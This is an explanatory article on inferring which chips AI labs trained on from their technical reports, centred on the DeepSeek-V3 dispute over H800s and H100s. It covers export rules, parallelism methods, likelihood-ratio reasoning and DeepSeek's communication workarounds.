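# What engineering choices in AI technical reports reveal about a lab's hardware

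## The chips in question and what a technical report says about them

When AI labs release a large model, they often publish a technical report describing its design, training and test results, usually without outside review. Outsiders read these reports for signs of what hardware the lab used. They have read Chinese labs' reports especially closely since 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China.

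The best-known dispute of this kind took place in January and February 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the export rules. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the lab had around 50,000 Nvidia chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, the faster chip that the rules kept out of China.

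### Five claims

Much of that argument was at cross purposes, because it mixed up five claims:

1. Chip type: which chip the lab trained the model on.
2. Final run: how many chips worked on the training run that produced the released model, leaving out experiments and failed runs.
3. Fleet: how many chips the lab owns or rents in all.
4. Location and ownership: where the chips stood and whose they were.
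5. Legality: whether anyone broke export rules in giving the lab the use of them.

DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips is for V3's final training run. The lab put that run at 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, working for one hour) and said the total left out earlier research and trial runs. The 50,000 figure is an estimate of the whole fleet. Patel and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, believed that DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and that the two firms used them at several sites for trading, research and serving users as well as for training. Both numbers can therefore be right. *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, from Tom's Hardware, contrasted the two. The larger number is relevant to how much money DeepSeek had invested over the years, but it is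 weak evidence that more than 2,048 chips trained V3.

Wang's claim concerned the type of chip as well as the number. In *DeepSeek*, the German technology site heise suggested that he had misunderstood, because the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so 50,000 Hopper chips need not be 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues made the same correction. Their breakdown had about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, plus H20s, but it doesn't show which of them trained V3. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that it must have been the H800, because DeepSeek's design choices only make sense for a lab that had nothing better.

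According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs reported that the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of six Chinese models carried patterns that match Blackwell chips. The group wrote that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located", as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, and it did not claim that anyone had broken the rules. Fernholz pointed out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*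 that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre. Legality depends on the type of chip, the date, the place and the owner together, so it can't be determined from the chip's name alone.

### How a lab spreads training over many chips

Training a language model means repeating one step many times. The model processes a batch of text, cut into tokens (word pieces), and predicts each next token. The software then measures the error, works backwards through the model's layers to find which way each weight should move, and moves it. V3 has 671 billion weights, which even at one byte each would not fit in the combined memory of eight H100s. Its training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 318 years on a single GPU. So engineers split the work across many GPUs, in four main ways.

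Data parallelism gives each of several groups of chips a full copy of the model. Each group processes different text, and at the end of a step the groups add up their corrections to keep the copies identical. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across several chips. Each chip computes a slice of the same layer, and the chips have to combine their slices before the next layer can start, so they exchange a lot of data many times in every step. Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to consecutive groups of chips. Less data crosses between groups than in tensor parallelism, but chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models and puts the model's sub-networks on different chips.

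Labs combine these methods. DeepSeek split V3 into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs, so one copy of the model took 1,024 GPUs and a cluster of 2,048 could hold two. It did not use tensor parallelism. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the lab's engineers, explains that the method is inefficient on the H800's slower links.

An MoE layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Zhao and colleagues put this at about 250 billion calculations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, a "dense" model that uses all its weights for every token. But most of the experts a token needs sit on other chips, so in every MoE layer its data has to travel there and the results have to come back.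 DeepSeek found that this traffic between servers would take about as long as the calculation, so it rearranged the work to run the two at the same time.

NVLink, Nvidia's own link, connects the GPUs inside one server, which in DeepSeek's cluster held eight. InfiniBand, a networking standard, connects the servers. An H800 can send 200 gigabytes a second over NVLink in each direction (about 160 in practice, according to Zhao and colleagues), and a 400-gigabit InfiniBand card can send 50. NVLink is therefore about four times as fast as the network on an H800, and would be nine times as fast on an H100 with the same network cards. Keeping traffic inside the server helps much more on H100s, so a good engineer would lay out the same training run differently on the two chips. This is why outsiders who want to know which chip a lab had look at its communication code.

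### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number and what those bits represent. Floating-point formats divide them into a sign, an exponent, which sets the range, and a mantissa, which sets the precision. BF16, the usual choice for training before FP8, uses 16 bits. FP8 uses eight, and FP4 uses four. NVIDIA (2022) introduced FP8 with the Hopper generation in two variants. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, while E5M2 has five and two, which gives it a wider range but less precision. Integer formats such as INT8 and INT4 have no exponent.

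Halving the bits in each number halves the memory the numbers take up. It also doubles the speed of calculation if the chip has circuits for the shorter format. The A100, which came before Hopper, has no FP8 circuits. Hopper chips have FP8 circuits but not FP4 circuits, and Blackwell chips have both.

### The chips themselves

Datasheets are easy to misread because chipmakers quote figures on different bases. Nvidia often quotes speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips two of every four numbers, and this doubles the speed a normal training run could reach. Its page for the GB200, a Blackwell product, lists 20 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) in FP8 for a "superchip" that contains two GPUs. That figure must include sparsity, because the page lists FP4 speed as 40 petaflops with sparsity and 20 without, and FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4. One GPU without sparsity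 therefore reaches 5 petaflops in FP8. Quoted link speeds can also differ by a factor of two, because some sources count one direction and others add both. The H100's 900 gigabytes a second is 450 each way.

The speeds below are per GPU. Computing speeds are in teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) without sparsity, and link speeds are the total for both directions. The figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The table gives the H800 the same computing speeds as the H100 because Patel and colleagues describe the two as equal in computing power. The second-to-last column counts streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the identical processing units in an Nvidia GPU. Software divides work equally among them, so the chip's output can reveal how many there are.

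| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Chip-to-chip link, GB/s | SMs | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | none | none | 600 | 108 | Unrestricted in 2021; barred from 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 900 | 132 | Barred from 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 400 | 132 | Made for China under the 2022 rule; barred October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | far below H100 | far below H100 | none | 900 | – | Made for China under the 2023 rule; on sale there January 2025; allowed November 2026 |
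| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 900 | 132 | Barred at first; allowed by November 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 148 | Needs a US licence |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 152 | Needs a US licence |
| AMD MI300X | – | – | – | – | AMD's own units | Restricted |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about half a 910C | – | – | – | none | Chinese-made |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | a little below H100 | – | – | – | none | Chinese-made |

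The two Ascend rows come from a comparison by Chris McGuire, a former US State Department official, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He described the 910C as two 910Bs in one package, with a stated speed equal to or slightly below the H100's, but thought its real performance was much worse. The AMD chip matters mainly because it could be mistaken for a Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...* reported UnemploymentLabs' view that someone could set up an AMD card to look like two groups of 148 or 152 units, the Blackwell counts.

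The H800 and the H20 have opposite weaknesses because the export rules changed between them. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made the H800 by keeping the H100's calculating speed and cutting NVLink, the connection between chips, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* dates the ban on the H800 and the related A800 to October 2023, about a year later. For the H20, its replacement, Nvidia kept NVLink at full speed and fitted 96 gigabytes of fast memory, but cut the calculating speed heavily. A lab without better chips would struggle with communication between chips on H800s and with arithmetic on H20s, so the workarounds in its technical report ought to differ.

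Whether a chip could legally be exported to China depends on the date as much as on its specifications. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, according to Patel and colleagues, before any restrictions existed. H800s that reached China before October 2023 were also within the rules, even if they were still being used for V3 in late 2024. By November 2026 the rules had changed again. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reported that Nvidia could ship the H200 and the H20 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the sales, but could not ship Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware knew of no law against Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips in other countries.

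### What labs disclose and what they leave out

DeepSeek was unusually open about V3. It named the chip and the number of chips, broke down the GPU-hours into main training (2.664 million), an extension to longer texts (119,000) and final tuning (5,000), and described the links between chips, how it split the work across them, and its number formats. It did not say where the cluster was, when or from whom it got the chips, or how many other chips it had. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could have supported 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the deployment to just over two thousand. This describes only one cluster, and a lab could truthfully write it while keeping other chips elsewhere.

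The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, because a figure would have shown that the lab had more GPUs than its story suggested. They may be right, but labs leave out hardware details so often that one omission is weak evidence.

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, measured how often the documentation for AI models discloses the hardware used. The team, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, took the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the platform in early May 2026. For each one they collected up to three documents: the model card (the description page on the platform), the linked research paper and the code repository. A classifier then searched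 these for signs of 14 chip makers, seven Western and seven Chinese. For example, the word "cuda", the name of Nvidia's programming platform, pointed to Nvidia, and "trainium" pointed to Amazon. One strong sign could be enough to identify the chip maker. Where the signs were weaker, a language model had to decide.

For more than 40 per cent of the 3,876 models, Ríos and colleagues could find no sign of the training hardware. They found Nvidia hardware for 1,581 models, about 41 per cent, which leaves less than a fifth for all other makers together. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab they could record as documenting its use of Huawei's Ascend chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek also trained on Ascend, but the lab had not included this in its model cards or technical reports. Some labs had published such information only in Chinese-language announcements, which were not among the three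 sources.

Closed models are no better documented. The research organisation Epoch AI lists training hardware for 38 per cent of the closed models in its database of notable models, and Ríos and colleagues noted that the share of developers who report it themselves must be even lower. Anthropic and OpenAI have public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither discloses which chips trained which model.

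The figures for open models are rough. Many model cards include sample code that loads the finished model onto a "cuda" device, which shows users how to run it on an Nvidia chip but doesn't necessarily reflect what the lab trained it on. Unless the classifier filtered out every such case, the Nvidia count is too high. Some of the 40 per cent may also have disclosed their hardware in a place or wording that the search missed, as Ríos and colleagues acknowledged. Ranking by downloads gives a small model that people run on laptops the same weight as one with 671 billion parameters, although the export-control debate is almost entirely about large models.

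A more basic limit is that Ríos and colleagues asked only about chip type, and for many models they could name no more than the maker. A lab that wrote only "trained on H100s" on its model card would pass their test without disclosing the size of the run, its chip fleet, where the chips were or whether it had them legally.

Labs can also choose to remove evidence of their hardware. The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 expected DeepSeek to strip out technical indicators of American chips before releasing its new model. DeepSeek published V4 in April. Whether or not it removed anything, UnemploymentLabs was able to match both versions to Blackwell from their weights seven months later.

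## How to weigh an engineering clue

Labs disclose little about their chips, so outsiders usually have to infer the hardware from the engineering. When a design choice fits the chip they suspect, they can easily count it as support without checking whether it fits the other candidates equally well. Intelligence analysts are prone to the same mistake. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer wrote about how people misjudge incomplete information in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he first wrote for his colleagues. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a procedure that works well for technical reports, with some changes.

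### Naming the rivals

The analyst lists every reasonable explanation before judging any of them. For DeepSeek-V3, the two obvious ones are that the lab trained the model on H800s, as it reported, or that it used H100s and misreported them. It could also have used a mixture of the two, or more H800s than the 2,048 it named. Heuer distinguishes unproved hypotheses from disproved ones, and only disproved ones should come off the list. His typical example of an unproved hypothesis is deception, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence.

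The analyst then draws up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and takes one piece of evidence at a time, asking how well it fits each hypothesis. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause fever. The analyst can drop evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. With the remaining evidence, Heuer recommends trying to reject hypotheses rather than confirm them, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a favourite theory.

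He illustrates this with invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement has no weight, because he might have made it whether or not he planned to retaliate. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. If the rival hypothesis is deliberate misreporting, DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s is like Saddam's, since a lab hiding H100s would also have named the H800. The lab's communication code is more like the radio traffic, because it is harder to fake.

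Heuer's questions are better than his table, which has done poorly in experiments. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases and asked them how probable two alternative hypotheses were in each. Some used Heuer's method in a software tool and the rest used no particular technique. Those who used the method were no more coherent, and they tended to score evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment tested whether their answers were consistent, not whether they were right. But Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2018 experiment in which professional analysts did slightly worse with the method than without it.

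They think part of the trouble is that Heuer never defined "consistent". Some users take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Heuer did suggest an optional refinement that removes the ambiguity by estimating how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. This should be the main method for judging technical reports.

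### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a clue if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to have used H800s or H100s, which gives odds of 1 to 1. The lab's report describes an elaborate workaround for slow links between chips. In this invented example, a lab with H800s would describe such a workaround with probability 0.6, and a lab with H100s, which have faster links, would do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, so the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of the H800, a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

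Now suppose the report also mentions a number format that 70 per cent of labs would use on either chip. The ratio is 1, so this clue doesn't change the reader's estimate. If it were the only clue, the estimate would still be 50 per cent.

A clue's strength depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rare clue can be as strong as a common one. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 would also have led to 86 per cent. The result also depends on the starting odds. If other evidence had already made the H100 four times as likely as the H800, the same workaround would raise the H800 only to 60 per cent.

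The least certain number is usually the probability of the clue under the rival hypothesis, because estimating it requires knowing what engineers with better chips would have done. If the 0.1 in the example were 0.05, the result would be 92 per cent, and if it were 0.3, only 67 per cent. Heuer recommends this kind of check on the few assumptions that drive a conclusion. Reporting the range of 67 to 92 per cent is more honest than reporting 86 per cent alone.

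### Three grades of clue

The strongest clues are things that only one chip can do. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis of Chinese models' weights, gives the best example. Training starts from random numbers, and the chip's SMs share the work of generating them, so the pattern depends on the SM count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the group reproduced the process with Blackwell's SM counts and got a match, which disappeared when they changed the counts. A Hopper chip would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance, so the likelihood ratio for Blackwell against Hopper is very large.

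Even this clue concerns only the chip that generated the starting values. Unemployment Labs wrote that it supports, "without proving", the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. A clue's grade also depends on which chips the reader is trying to tell apart. The H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern, as Financial Express reported, so this clue has a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling an H800 from an H100.

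A number format may not be a clue of this grade, even when it looks like one. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) lists FP4 and FP6 among the formats that Blackwell's matrix circuits newly support, but engineers can emulate a short format in software on an older chip, losing only the speed.

Weaker clues are choices that any chip allows but that are worth the effort on only one. DeepSeek's custom communication code for V3 is an example. Engineers with H100s could have written it but had less reason to, because the H100's NVLink is more than twice as fast as the H800's. The likelihood ratio is well above 1 but far below that of a physical trace, because a team might, for instance, carry over code from an older cluster or write one version to run on two kinds of chip. The second possibility matters for DeepSeek, which owned both H800s and H100s if Patel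 and colleagues were right.

The weakest clues fit one chip no better than another. Training in FP8, for example, counts against the older A100 but fits the H800 and the H100 equally well. Its likelihood ratio between those two is 1, and even ten such clues would leave the odds unchanged.

### Several clues from one report

The likelihood ratios of independent clues multiply, so two clues with a ratio of 6 each would turn even odds into 36 to 1, or 97 per cent. But a technical report's clues are rarely independent, because one team made all the design choices and decided which to describe. In V3, the custom communication code and the decision to avoid tensor parallelism both follow from slow links between chips. A reader who has already taken one into account should be less surprised by the other, whichever chip the lab used. If the second clue then has a probability of 0.9 on an H800 and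 0.6 on an H100, its ratio is 1.5, and the two clues together turn even odds into 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

Further detail makes it less likely that an honest lab with H100s wrote the report, since such a lab would have no reason to solve the H800's problems repeatedly. It does much less to rule out a dishonest lab, which would try to keep its account consistent.

A second document from the same lab is not independent evidence. In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues added that each server had eight network cards to make up for the slower NVLink. This is useful for checking that DeepSeek's account is consistent over time, but Zhao and colleagues are DeepSeek's own engineers. Similarly, the press articles about the Blackwell patterns all go back to one analysis by Unemployment Labs, so they count as one piece of evidence. That analysis is more independent of DeepSeek's account than another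 DeepSeek paper would be, because it relies on the weights and not on what the lab wrote about them.

People find it hard to allow for overlap between clues. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which users of Heuer's method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. When the experimenters made the overlap more obvious, the users did so even more.

### What the lab wants readers to believe

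A lab may have reasons to omit, understate or advertise its hardware. A lab with chips it should not have would want to leave them out or name permitted ones instead. A lab that wants to look efficient has a reason to report few chips, even if all of them were legal. A lab that wants to look independent of American suppliers has a reason to publicise Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes an advertisement in which Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, described its image model GLM-Image as "trained entirely on domestic chips". Epoch pointed out that such advertisements don't reveal how much computing power the lab has or how it uses it.

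Heuer suggests rating each piece of evidence by how easily someone could fake it and how much they would want to. The likelihood ratio can account for this. In the earlier example, a lab with H100s described the workaround with probability 0.1. If one in five such labs would publish a cover story, and those labs described the workaround as often as a real H800 lab does, with probability 0.6, the overall probability for a lab with H100s would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.2. The likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 3, and the reader's probability that the lab used H800s would be 75 per cent instead of 86. If every lab with H100s would publish a cover story, the ratio would be 1 and the workaround would provide no evidence about which chips the lab used.

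Some clues are easier to fake than others. Anyone can invent a number such as 2,048, and an outsider can at best check whether it is consistent with the other figures. A detailed design is riskier to invent, because other engineers can build it and will notice if it doesn't work or brings no benefit. Outsiders do reuse DeepSeek's published work. *HyperOffload* (2026), a paper on managing chip memory, includes training tests on the V3 model, in which its technique shortened each training step by between 2 and 12.3 per cent. These tests show that V3's design is public in enough detail for others to train it, but they don't verify DeepSeek's communication code, let alone its chip count.

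Successful reuse can show that a method works, but a lab with better chips could have developed a working method too. Reuse mainly suggests that a cover story would have taken more work, since the lab would have had to do real engineering for chips it wasn't using. That is a reason to lower the one-in-five figure, though not to zero.

### Silence is not proof of concealment

Readers who are alert to deception can make the opposite mistake and treat a lab's silence as an admission. Missing evidence can be informative, as in the Sherlock Holmes story Heuer recalls, where the vital clue is that a dog did not bark in the night. But Heuer also asks why the evidence is missing. The thing may never have happened, it may normally leave no visible sign, somebody may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked.

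AI labs often don't disclose their hardware. Going by the audit by Ríos and colleagues, a lab with nothing to hide has a roughly 0.4 probability of staying silent. If we suppose the probability is 0.9 for a lab with something to hide, the likelihood ratio is 2.25. A reader who first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a lab was hiding something should raise that to 20 per cent if the lab is silent. That may justify a closer look, but the lab probably has nothing to hide.

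A missing figure is better evidence of a deliberate omission when the lab has published such figures before. DeepSeek, for example, left compute out of its R1 paper only a month after giving detailed figures for V3. Even then, the omission is only weak evidence about what the figure would have shown.

The mistake is most serious when someone counts both a clue and its absence as support for a theory. The US official who spoke to Reuters claimed that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips and would remove the signs. Anyone who accepted both claims could have read traces of Blackwell in the model as proof that DeepSeek used the chips, and a lack of traces as proof of a clean-up. But by the rules of probability, if finding a trace makes Blackwell use more likely, finding none must make it less likely, though perhaps only a little.

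If a report shows no traces of Blackwells, a reader should lower their estimate that the lab has them, but by less the more likely the lab was to remove the traces. Suppose a lab with Blackwells would remove the traces with probability 0.7, and a lab without them would have none. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then 0.7 divided by 1, and a reader who started at 50 per cent should go down to 41. If a lab with Blackwells was certain to remove the traces, the reader should stay at 50 per cent, which is the highest the estimate can be after finding nothing.

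## Communication workarounds in the DeepSeek-V3 report

DeepSeek described in unusual detail the code it wrote to move data between GPUs while training V3. Commentators took the effort behind this code as a sign that the lab had only H800s, and theirs is the best-known attempt to infer a lab's chips from its engineering. However, the H800's disadvantage is its slow NVLink, which connects GPUs inside a server. Most of DeepSeek's workarounds reduce traffic between servers, over InfiniBand, where an H100 with the same network card would be just as slow.

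### How much data has to move

Of V3's 61 layers, 58 are MoE layers. Each MoE layer has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which the model picks eight for each token. DeepSeek spread the 256 over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each GPU held four of them and each server held 32.

The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. In every MoE layer, the GPU that holds the token sends this list to the GPUs with the chosen experts, a step called the dispatch. It then adds together the results they send back, a step called the combine. DeepSeek sent the outgoing lists in FP8, at one byte per number, and the results in BF16, at two. A round trip to one server therefore transfers 7,168 + 14,336 = 21,504 bytes. Training adds a second round trip in the backward pass, which brings the total to 43,008 bytes.

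DeepSeek did not publish the next step, but its figures are enough to work it out. If each token's list goes to four servers in each of 58 layers, the traffic is 43,008 × 4 × 58 bytes, or about 10 megabytes per token. A network card that sends 50 gigabytes a second needs 200 microseconds for that. The calculation for the same token, about 250 billion operations, would take 126 microseconds at the H800's full FP8 speed and about 250 at half speed, which is a more realistic guess. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of calculation to communication at roughly 1:1, which is consistent with these estimates. The traffic estimate is slightly high because some of a token's experts will be in its own server.

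Neither the 10 megabytes nor the 200 microseconds depends on whether the GPU is an H800 or an H100.

### Two hops

DeepSeek sent one copy of each token to each server that held any of its eight chosen experts, rather than a separate copy to each expert. The copy went over InfiniBand to the GPU in the same position as the sender, so GPU 3 in one server always sent to GPU 3 in another. That GPU then passed the token over NVLink to the GPUs in its server that held the chosen experts. On the way back, the experts' results went over NVLink to one GPU, which added them up and returned a single sum over InfiniBand.

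If expert selection were random, a token's eight experts would sit in 5.3 different servers on average (calculated from 32 experts per server). The two hops would then cut InfiniBand traffic by about a third compared with sending eight separate copies. However, GPUs have to spend time forwarding data, which isn't part of the model's own computation.

The rule about matching positions comes from the way DeepSeek wired its cluster. Each server had eight GPUs and eight 400-gigabit network cards, and each GPU-card pair in a server belonged to a different network, or "plane". Data for a GPU on another plane has to make a hop inside a server. Zhao and colleagues chose this layout because it connects many GPUs with only two layers of switches. They estimate the cost at $72 million for 16,384 GPUs, about $4,400 per GPU, compared with $491 million for a conventional three-layer network of 65,536 GPUs,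 about $7,500 per GPU. They note that Nvidia's standard communication library has a feature called PXN for working across separate planes. So a lab that wanted a cheap network would have had a reason to use two hops with any Nvidia GPU.

### At most four servers

DeepSeek also built a limit into the model itself: each token can use experts on at most four of the eight servers. The software scores each server by adding the token's two highest match scores among that server's 32 experts. It then chooses the token's eight experts from the four servers with the highest totals.

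Limiting each token to experts in four servers reduces the average from about 5.3 servers to four, which saves another quarter of the InfiniBand traffic. However, a token sometimes loses an expert that suits it because that expert is in a fifth server. DeepSeek used a similar restriction in its previous model, V2, where it limited the number of devices rather than servers.

DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to experts on at most four nodes. This limit is harder to invent than a chip count, because it is part of the released model and engineers who run V3 have to reproduce it. But it reduces InfiniBand traffic, which a lab with H100s would also want to do.

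### The ratio between the two links

DeepSeek's limit of 3.2 experts per server, averaged for each token, is the one number in its report that does depend directly on the chip. After a token arrives over InfiniBand, the receiving GPU copies it for each chosen expert and sends the copies over NVLink. If a server holds too many of the token's experts, NVLink becomes the slower hop. Over four servers, the limit would allow up to 13 experts per token.

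The table gives the same figures for an H100 with the same network card. All speeds are in gigabytes per second per GPU, in one direction. The H100 figures are calculated, and the practical NVLink speed assumes that an H100 would reach 80 per cent of its rated speed, as DeepSeek's H800s did.

| | H800 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, rated | 200 | 450 |
| InfiniBand, rated | 50 | 50 |
| Ratio of rated speeds | 4 : 1 | 9 : 1 |
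| NVLink, in practice | 160 | 360 |
| Experts per server before NVLink is the slower hop | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Experts per token over four servers | 13 | 29 |

The stated 3.2 clearly fits the H800 and not the H100, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek calculated the figure by dividing a practical NVLink speed of 160 gigabytes a second by a rated InfiniBand speed of 50, rather than measuring how many experts its tokens used. Because the calculation starts from the H800's link speed, the result was bound to fit the H800. Mixing practical and rated speeds also explains why the result is 3.2 and not 4. Zhao and colleagues later gave 40 gigabytes a second as the practical InfiniBand speed, which makes the ratio 4:1.

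DeepSeek's use of the model is more informative. V3 sends each token to eight experts in up to four servers, or about two per server, well below 3.2. The next table, also calculated, shows how long one token's traffic would take on each link with a limit of eight, four or two servers. Times are in microseconds, for all 58 layers, at the practical NVLink speeds above.

| Server limit | InfiniBand, either chip | NVLink, H800 | NVLink, H100 |
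|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 125 | 55 |
| 4 (V3) | 200 | 125 | 55 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 55 |

The two hops overlap, so the slower one determines the total time. With a limit of four servers, InfiniBand is the slower hop on both chips, and H100s would not have moved V3's traffic any faster. With a limit of two, the time would fall to 125 microseconds on an H800 and 100 on an H100, so a lab with H100s would have had slightly more to gain from a tighter limit. It might still have kept four to give tokens a wider choice of experts. The choice of four is therefore only weak evidence that the lab used H800s.

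Zhao and colleagues described the eight network cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink. That may have been their reason, but H100 servers also normally have one card per GPU. In August 2024, DeepSeek's engineers described their planned servers, with one card per GPU, as comparable in this respect to Nvidia's H100 machines.

### Processors set aside for communication

The H800 has no separate circuit for forwarding tokens from InfiniBand to NVLink, so DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (SMs) for the job, or about 15 per cent. Across 2,048 GPUs, that equals all the SMs of about 310 GPUs. The loss may be smaller in practice, because Zhao and colleagues gave the number as "up to 20".

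DeepSeek divided the 20 SMs into ten channels. During the dispatch, some groups of threads in each channel send over InfiniBand, some forward from InfiniBand to NVLink and some receive from NVLink. During the combine, they do the same in reverse and add up results on the way. The software moves threads between these jobs as the load changes.

The other 112 SMs keep calculating, but the communication can slow them down by filling the L2 cache, a small, fast memory that all the SMs share. To reduce this, DeepSeek tuned the size of the data chunks it sent and wrote some instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia GPUs. PTX is one step below CUDA, the language most programmers use, and gives finer control over the chip but takes more skill and time.

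DeepSeek clearly regarded the reserved SMs as a waste, pointing out that their matrix circuits sit almost idle and asking chipmakers to build a separate processor for communication. But SMs on an H100 would have to do the same work of passing tokens between the two kinds of link, adding up results and arranging data in memory. With V3's two experts per server, an H100 and an H800 would each have to forward about 100 gigabytes a second when InfiniBand is running at full speed.

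### DualPipe

The workarounds so far reduce the traffic. DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for its 16 pipeline stages, hides what is left behind useful work.

In an ordinary pipeline, a GPU that has sent its tokens to their experts may have to wait for the results. DualPipe pairs forward work (prediction) on one batch with backward work (correction) on another, and divides each into attention (the part of a layer that relates tokens to each other), dispatch, the experts' calculations and combine. While the GPU communicates for one batch, it calculates for the other.

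DualPipe needs every GPU to have both forward and backward work at nearly all times, so it feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends. The GPUs that handle the first layers for batches going one way handle the last layers for batches going the other way.

The schedule also shortens the idle time, or "bubble", while the pipeline fills and drains. DeepSeek compared it with two existing schedules, 1F1B and ZB1P. 1F1B, a common schedule, alternates forward and backward pieces, while ZB1P postpones the corrections to the weights to fill gaps. In the formulas below, PP is the number of stages, F is the time for a forward piece, B is the time for a backward piece, W is the part of B spent computing the weight corrections, and F&B is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pair.

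| Schedule | Idle time | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 90 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 60 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 24.5 |

The example uses 16 stages and invented times. Calculation takes one unit forward and two units backward, and W is half of the backward calculation. Communication adds 1.5 units in each direction. This makes F 2.5, B 3.5 and W 1, with equal amounts of calculation and communication. If all the communication overlaps with calculation, F&B is 3 instead of 6, and idle time falls by almost three quarters compared with 1F1B. Halving F&B matters more, because it applies to every pair of batches, while the idle time occurs only once per training step.

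DualPipe needs two copies of the model's weights, one for each direction. The second copy took little extra memory because DeepSeek had spread the experts so widely that each GPU held only a small share of the weights. Memory for intermediate results rises by one sixteenth. Engineers also have to adjust by hand how many SMs communicate and how many calculate.

DualPipe would be almost as useful on H100s, since the delays it hides come mostly from InfiniBand. DeepSeek claimed that the schedule has advantages even when there is little communication to hide.

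### No tensor parallelism

NVLink's speed most directly affects DeepSeek's decision not to use tensor parallelism, because tensor parallelism creates heavy traffic that usually stays within one server. Zhao and colleagues gave the H800's limited NVLink speed as their reason.

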